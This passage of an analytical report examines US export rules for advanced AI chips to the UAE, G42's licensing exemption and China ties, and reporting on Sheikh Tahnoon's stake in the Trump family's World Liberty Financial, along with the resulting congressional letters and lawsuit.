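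For AI chips the change is narrower. BIS had been enforcing its licence requirement for the most advanced chips only in certain groups of countries, including D:4, and for companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Moving the UAE out of D:4 would have ended the requirement there, so the rule expressly keeps it and then exempts a list of buyers:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces
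- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

All other buyers in the UAE still need a licence, including state-owned corporations and government contractors, unless BIS adds them to the list. The law firm Greenberg Traurig cautioned that some companies may benefit less than the headlines suggested. BIS also said it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX.

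The rule sets no public limit on how many chips G42 can buy, as Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) pointed out, so the old allocation of 100,000 a year no longer constrains the company.

The approval for G42 and Core42 is temporary, however, while the American companies' approvals have no end date. The Journal reported that G42 could buy freely for at least nine months, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). This matches the rule's text, under which the approval began on 10 July 2026 and expires automatically 270 days later, on 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. "At least" is also accurate, because BIS can extend the period.

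### The case for and against the rule

The government presents the new status as a reward for an ally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and its commitment to preventing diversion. The bureau keeps an export control officer in the country. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to match its AI building at home with investment in the United States. Supporters of closer ties had argued for years that shutting the Emiratis out would push them towards Beijing, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a July 2026 Journal story.

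Just Security, which makes the fullest case against the deal, argues that Washington gave up its control over Emirati computing power for very little, since the UAE made no new security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia. The promise of matching investment dated from 2025. Critics also note that G42's royal owner has financial ties to the Trump family through the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial.

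Their most serious objection concerns remote access. Washington had limited Chinese use of Emirati data centres through conditions in export licences, and those conditions lapse when a buyer no longer needs a licence. The rule requires every end user of the chips to be on the approved list and leaves separate restrictions on forbidden users and uses in force, but it sets no terms for renting out computing time. Commerce's interim rule of November 2026 may narrow this gap because it also covers computing power supplied to Chinese companies.

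Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 had also agreed to build a system through which US officials could check who was using its clusters, TNW reported. If the system works as Helberg described, it addresses part of the objection. But the July rule does not make the exemption depend on the system, so Washington has less leverage if G42 stops cooperating.

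### G42's plan to become an American company

The BIS rule requires G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply for new approval, but it does not define the phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which would give Washington more oversight of its operations.

The Journal reported in July 2026 that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. In September, according to TNW, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake and were also considering setting up a new company in the United States. They had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions.

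TNW argues that only American ownership would free G42 from having to renew its access, and that nobody can finance a multi-gigawatt project on permission that keeps expiring. The second point is persuasive, but American ownership may not be enough to end the renewals. The binding part of the rule contains no condition about who owns G42. It ends the approval in April unless BIS acts, so even an American-owned G42 would still need a decision from the bureau. A sale would also be difficult, because buyers would be taking control of a company that is central to the Emirati state's plans and chaired by the president's brother.

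### Saudi Arabia's position

Saudi Arabia gained nothing from the July rule and still needs American approval for its chips. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment as the UAE, and doubts that Washington can favour one partner for long.

In October 2026, Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of new capacity with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That comes to about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The first are due to be installed in late 2026, and a newer generation is due to follow in 2027. Even if these chips are in addition to the 35,000 already licensed, the total is about a tenth of the 600,000 that Humain once advertised.

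The company still plans more than six gigawatts of capacity and says it is on schedule. In September 2026 it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Stargate UAE costs roughly $30 billion a gigawatt, and at that price $2.5 billion would pay for less than a tenth of a gigawatt.

### The Iran war and the state of Stargate UAE

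By 2026 Gulf data centres were constrained by military attacks as well as licences. After the US and Israel struck Iran, it fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host US forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that showed a map of the site, which is near an air base used by American troops.

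The war also weakens the economic case for building data centres in the UAE. Before the war, a 100-megawatt data centre there took about 22 months to connect, slightly less than in the United States, according to a model described by Just Security. The model then adds a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and a yearly war-insurance premium of 0.5 per cent of the capital spent. Under those assumptions, returns in the UAE fall below those in the United States. The assumptions are modest for a country under missile fire, though Gulf governments may build for strategic reasons even when returns are lower.

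Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September 2026 that the UAE was redesigning the five-gigawatt campus. It will probably spread data centres across the country instead of filling a single ten-square-mile site. Officials were considering air defences and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned but the details were under continuous review, which does not contradict the report.

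Reuters' sources expected Stargate UAE itself to continue on its original site with extra protection. As of 26 October, its first 200 megawatts were still due to start operating before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). That would be a fifth of the cluster and 4 per cent of the planned campus. The UAE Embassy has given a higher figure of 500 megawatts for the campus in 2026.

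OpenAI has meanwhile deepened its ties with Abu Dhabi by signing agreements on energy, investment and government services, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. Lee adds that regional funds were reportedly discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. On 18 November, before Huang's reinstatement, Hancock (2026) wrote in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that the upheaval at Nvidia had raised a new worry about the Gulf's dependence on one supplier.

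## What did the Journal find about Sheikh Tahnoon's investment and G42's ties to China?

On 31 January 2026 the Journal reported that representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon had secretly agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump and Witkoff families' cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. They signed the deal four days before Trump took office. World Liberty confirmed the sale but denied any link to chips. In July the Journal described how a CIA officer sent to assess G42, the AI company Tahnoon chairs, ended up helping it ease Washington's worries about China.

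### The contract

The January story, *'Spy Sheikh' Bought Secret Stake in Trump Company*, is by Sam Kessler, Rebecca Ballhaus, Eliot Brown and Angus Berwick. The buyer was Aryam Investment 1, a company backed by Tahnoon, and the president's son Eric Trump signed for World Liberty. Aryam was to pay half the price, $250 million, up front. Of this, $187 million was for Trump family entities and at least $31 million for entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, according to Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026). Together, that is at least 87 per cent of the first instalment. House Oversight Democrats (2026), in a letter that draws on press accounts, add that Trump personally owns 70 per cent of one of the family entities.

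The price valued World Liberty at just over $1 billion. When the company launched in late 2024, its only product was its own cryptocurrency, which it sold to investors for $550 million, according to Weiss (2026) in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*.

The deal also brought G42 executives into World Liberty. Chief executive Peng Xiao and general counsel Martin Edelman took two of the five seats on World Liberty's board, alongside Eric Trump and Witkoff's son Zach. A third, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser and kept his job at G42, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security FOR SALE*.

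The Journal cited company documents as well as people familiar with the matter, which gives this story a firmer basis than most of its reporting on chip policy. It also found two companies called Aryam Investment 1, one registered in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi. A World Liberty spokesperson then confirmed to Fortune that the transaction took place, but did not confirm the individual payments, so those figures still depend on the Journal's documents and sources.

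### The replies

World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, called any connection with the administration's chip decisions "100% false". He said Trump and Witkoff had no role in the deal and had not been involved in the company since taking office, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm*. The White House also denied a connection, and its spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, said Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and there were "no conflicts of interest". A person close to Witkoff said he took no part in the negotiations over G42, though officials briefed him on them. G42 did not immediately respond to Fortune.

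The trust is a weak defence. It changes who manages Trump's assets, but he still gains when they do well, and one of his children signed the contract with Aryam.

In November 2026, Trump confirmed that he co-owns World Liberty but said "I know nothing" when asked about the Emirati investment, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026). If he was unaware of the stake in 2025, that would be evidence against a deliberate exchange in that year's chip decisions. That argument is harder to apply to the July 2026 rule that exempted G42 from licensing, because the Journal's story had been public for more than five months by then.

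### The earlier New York Times investigation

The New York Times examined the Emirati money before the Journal found the stake. Its September 2025 article *Anatomy of Two Giant Deals*, by Eric Lipton and colleagues, covered the chip agreement and a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance by MGX, Tahnoon's investment fund. MGX paid in USD1, a stablecoin issued by World Liberty. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, in this case one dollar.

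The $2 billion went to Binance, and the Trump family's gain from it is indirect. A stablecoin's issuer holds reserves to back the tokens and earns interest on those reserves while the tokens stay in circulation. Binance's digital wallets still held more than $2 billion of USD1 in July 2025. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg calculation that even a 4 per cent yield on that sum would bring in $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million.

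The Journal's discovery went further because it concerned ownership. In May 2025, Fortune had asked Eric Trump whether G42 was behind World Liberty. Weiss recalls that he declined to name the investors and said only that "we've got some pretty meaningful investors".

### Did the investment influence the chip decisions?

Several facts are consistent with an exchange of money for chips. The buyer, Sheikh Tahnoon, was the official who had been asking Washington for chips, and he chaired G42, the company that wanted them. He paid a large sum for half of a start-up with almost no business, and both sides kept the purchase secret for a year. Forbes headlined its February 2026 analysis *Why The Trump-UAE Crypto Deal Made No Financial Sense—For The Emiratis*. Within four months of the signing, the administration had repealed the cap on the UAE's chip imports and agreed in outline to let G42 buy chips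 directly, although some of its security officials objected.

G42 waited ten months after the contract for its first licence. That fits less well with the idea that the president was repaying a favour, since he could presumably have moved faster. But the officials who held up the chips may not have known about the stake, so the delay doesn't rule out a favour from the president.

The treatment of Saudi Arabia is better evidence that the UAE did not simply buy its access to chips. On the day G42 received its licence, the Saudi company Humain received one for the same number of chips, and Humain had no part in the World Liberty contract. The administration also loosened controls on sales to China that year. Its officials argued throughout that American technology should spread before Huawei's did, and that explains most of what the UAE received, even without the cryptocurrency deal.

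The Emiratis had also publicly offered a much larger inducement. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Tahnoon met Trump at the White House in 2025 to present a plan for $1.4 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The Biden administration had decided to let the UAE have advanced chips, with conditions, before the World Liberty contract was signed.

The sequence of events therefore establishes a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove that the payment was made in exchange for the chip decisions. Whatever his motives, Trump had a conflict because he was deciding what to sell to a company whose chairman had just paid his family $187 million. Proof of an exchange would require a message, a witness or an official record linking the payment to the decisions. The Democrats who have pressed the matter hardest don't cite any such evidence. Senate Banking Democrats write that the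 decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme.

### G42's ties to China

The objection to selling chips to G42 is older than the World Liberty deal and doesn't depend on it. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Huawei had provided G42's technology infrastructure and that the CIA had written a classified report on Xiao, according to Fortune (2023). The Decoder noted that the CIA report's conclusions were not public. When a Fortune journalist asked Xiao about the Times article two days after it appeared, he said he had not finished reading it. By then, Biden officials had urged G42 to cut its Chinese ties and raised the possibility of sanctions.

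Xiao's career added to the suspicion. He was born in China, studied in Hawaii and worked for an American software company. In 2015 he moved to the UAE to run the AI division of DarkMatter, which helped the Emirati authorities spy on activists, journalists and rival governments. The Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American* relays this account from the Journal. During the Covid-19 pandemic G42 also worked with the Chinese genomics company BGI on a large testing centre.

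The most serious allegation is that China used technology from the UAE to upgrade its missiles. Demetri Sevastopulo of the Financial Times reported this in October 2025, attributing it to US intelligence from the Biden years. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee say G42 supplied the technology and describe it as American. The intelligence is secret, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is or how much the technology helped. But the Trump administration had access to the intelligence when it licensed chips for G42 less than four weeks after the article appeared.

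G42 promised to sell its Chinese investments to gain access to American technology. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, was taking over G42's China fund. Senate Democrats treat this as an attempt to disguise G42's ties to China. The transfer took the fund off G42's books, but that is a narrower step than selling it to an outside buyer.

### The CIA officer in Abu Dhabi

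The Wall Street Journal's *The CIA Operative Who Spied on the U.A.E*, published on 19 July 2026, describes how G42 tried to win Washington's trust. In spring 2023 Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, told Tahnoon in Abu Dhabi that the UAE had to choose between American and Chinese technology. That June US officials gave Tahnoon a list of demands, including an independent audit of G42, which he accepted. Estevez later concluded that the company was keeping its promises, but others in the administration disagreed, and the White House asked the CIA to find out whether it was.

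The CIA sent Jonny Gannon, a veteran officer, to work under cover at the US embassy. He collected intelligence on G42 and met regularly with Tahnoon and Xiao. When the agency found something that contradicted Xiao's assurances, Gannon unofficially told him or the Emirati authorities, and the problem soon disappeared. G42 removed $150 million worth of Huawei equipment, and Xiao promised Americans access to its data centres and staff, Nasha Niva reports.

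This method makes the results hard to interpret. A company that fixes each fault as soon as it hears about it may be cooperating in good faith, but it also learns which of its activities American intelligence can see, and it could hide a problem as easily as solve it. Removing the Huawei equipment was expensive and visible, so it is better evidence of good faith than the disappearance of problems that only intelligence agencies could observe.

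Officials in Washington remained divided. National Security Council officials who supported cooperation distrusted the CIA analysts' assessments and called Gannon for his personal view. In June 2024 he flew to Washington with Tahnoon on the Emirati royal family's Boeing 787. At Tahnoon's estate in Virginia, Xiao told officials from both camps that the work of DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese developer, could soon threaten American leadership in AI unless the United States worked with G42. The Americans argued about it in front of their hosts. DeepSeek's success seven months later made his warning about the company more credible, but it didn't show that working with G42 would address the threat.

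The Biden administration eventually settled on a framework that allowed the UAE to get chips under strict conditions, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*. Microsoft had already invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The Jerusalem Post reports that the deal put Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on G42's board and came with a binding security agreement drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

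Gannon retired in the summer of 2025, according to the Middle East Institute. He now works as a consultant and helps American businesspeople in the Emirates, so he has a commercial interest in good relations with the people he once assessed. That doesn't discredit his work in 2023 and 2024, but it is a reason for caution about any favourable account of G42 that comes from him.

Washington exempted G42 from licensing eighteen months after the World Liberty investment contract, although Nasha Niva's summary says it lifted its main restrictions on the company soon after the investment. Tahnoon had also spent much of 2023 and 2024 persuading Biden administration officials, which makes it harder to attribute the change to the investment.

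### How Congress used the reporting

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, responded to the January story within days. On 4 February he wrote to the US attorney in Delaware, where one of the Aryam companies was registered. In the letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he argued that the investment might breach the Constitution's ban on foreign emoluments, which stops federal office-holders from accepting payments or gifts from foreign states without Congress's consent.

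A week later, fifteen House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate the chip approvals. Two of their eight requests could help show what led to the approvals. They asked whether the decision began in the White House or at Commerce, and whether career staff or political appointees had decided on the licences. They also wrongly treated the outline agreement of May 2025 as an approval to export 500,000 chips.

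In a June letter (Senate Banking Democrats, 2026), five senior Senate Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren, asked the Republican chairmen of their committees to hold hearings. They wanted officials to explain under oath what they had known about the payments and when.

The Senate Banking Democrats' report makes the broadest accusation. It lists ten policy actions that it says benefited the UAE:

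- four on chips: the repeal of the AI diffusion rule, the May 2025 agreement, G42's November licence, and G42's part in a State Department programme to secure the AI supply chain
- two on foreign investment: approval of G42's stake in the American chip designer Cerebras, and a faster review process for trusted foreign investors
- two on Binance: regulators dropped a lawsuit against the exchange, and Trump pardoned its founder, Changpeng Zhao
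- a $1.4 billion arms sale
- MGX's purchase of 15 per cent of TikTok's American business

The list shows how much business the two governments had with each other, but some items are better evidence than others. The repeal of the diffusion rule lifted the cap on every country that had one, not only the UAE. The approval of an Emirati company's investment is more specific, though the report gives no evidence that World Liberty affected it.

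One party wrote these letters and the report to put pressure on the other. They also add little independent confirmation, because they cite the Journal for the main facts of the investment. The House letter takes its figures from a CNBC article that appeared the day after the Journal's story under almost the same headline. But the letter draws on MGX's website for its finding that the fund's board included the same G42 executives who sat on World Liberty's.

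### The bank and the lawsuit

Tahnoon's ties to the Trump family's business have since extended to banking. On 14 August 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, gave preliminary approval for a World Liberty trust bank that would issue USD1 and manage its reserves. On 27 August the Journal reported, in *Trump Family's New Crypto Bank Is Backed by Abu Dhabi Sheikh*, that Tahnoon and co-investors held 49 per cent of the bank's holding company. They invested through StringZ Holding RSC, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). The White House again said there were no conflicts of interest.

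The regulator attached unusual documents to its approval, in which three indirect investors in the holding company promised not to seek board seats or try to influence management. Eric Trump signed one of them, according to Ledger Insights' *OCC grants World Liberty Trust a preliminary trust charter, with notable smallprint*. Investors must also give management the votes on any holding above 9.9 per cent. These terms limit the investors' control of the bank but not their financial interest in it, which is the source of the conflict over chips. Warren had asked the Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, whether World Liberty's application disclosed the Emirati firm as a principal shareholder. He declined to discuss the details, Banking Dive reported.

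On 22 October J. Benjamin Greenberg, a shareholder in Circle, sued Trump, World Liberty, its holding company and Witkoff in federal court on Circle's behalf. Circle issues USDC, a stablecoin that competes with USD1. Greenberg argues that the $500 million purchase and the $2 billion Binance transaction violated the emoluments ban and harmed Circle's business. He wants the defendants to give up their gains, pay damages and disclose any other foreign cryptocurrency payments to Trump, according to FintecDaily's *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026). *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (Henderson, 2026) reports that World Liberty says it follows all US laws.

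Greenberg faces difficulties with both transactions. Aryam signed its contract before Trump took office, and the emoluments ban applies to officeholders, so the dates of the payments may matter more than the date of the deal. For the second transaction, he has to show that Circle suffered a loss. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, has said that MGX chose to pay in USD1, but that doesn't prove MGX would otherwise have used Circle's coin. If the case gets far enough for the court to order disclosure, it could bring out the internal records that Democrats have requested in their letters.

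In late November, a Democratic lawmaker again questioned the timing of the investment, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). World Liberty and the White House repeated their denials.
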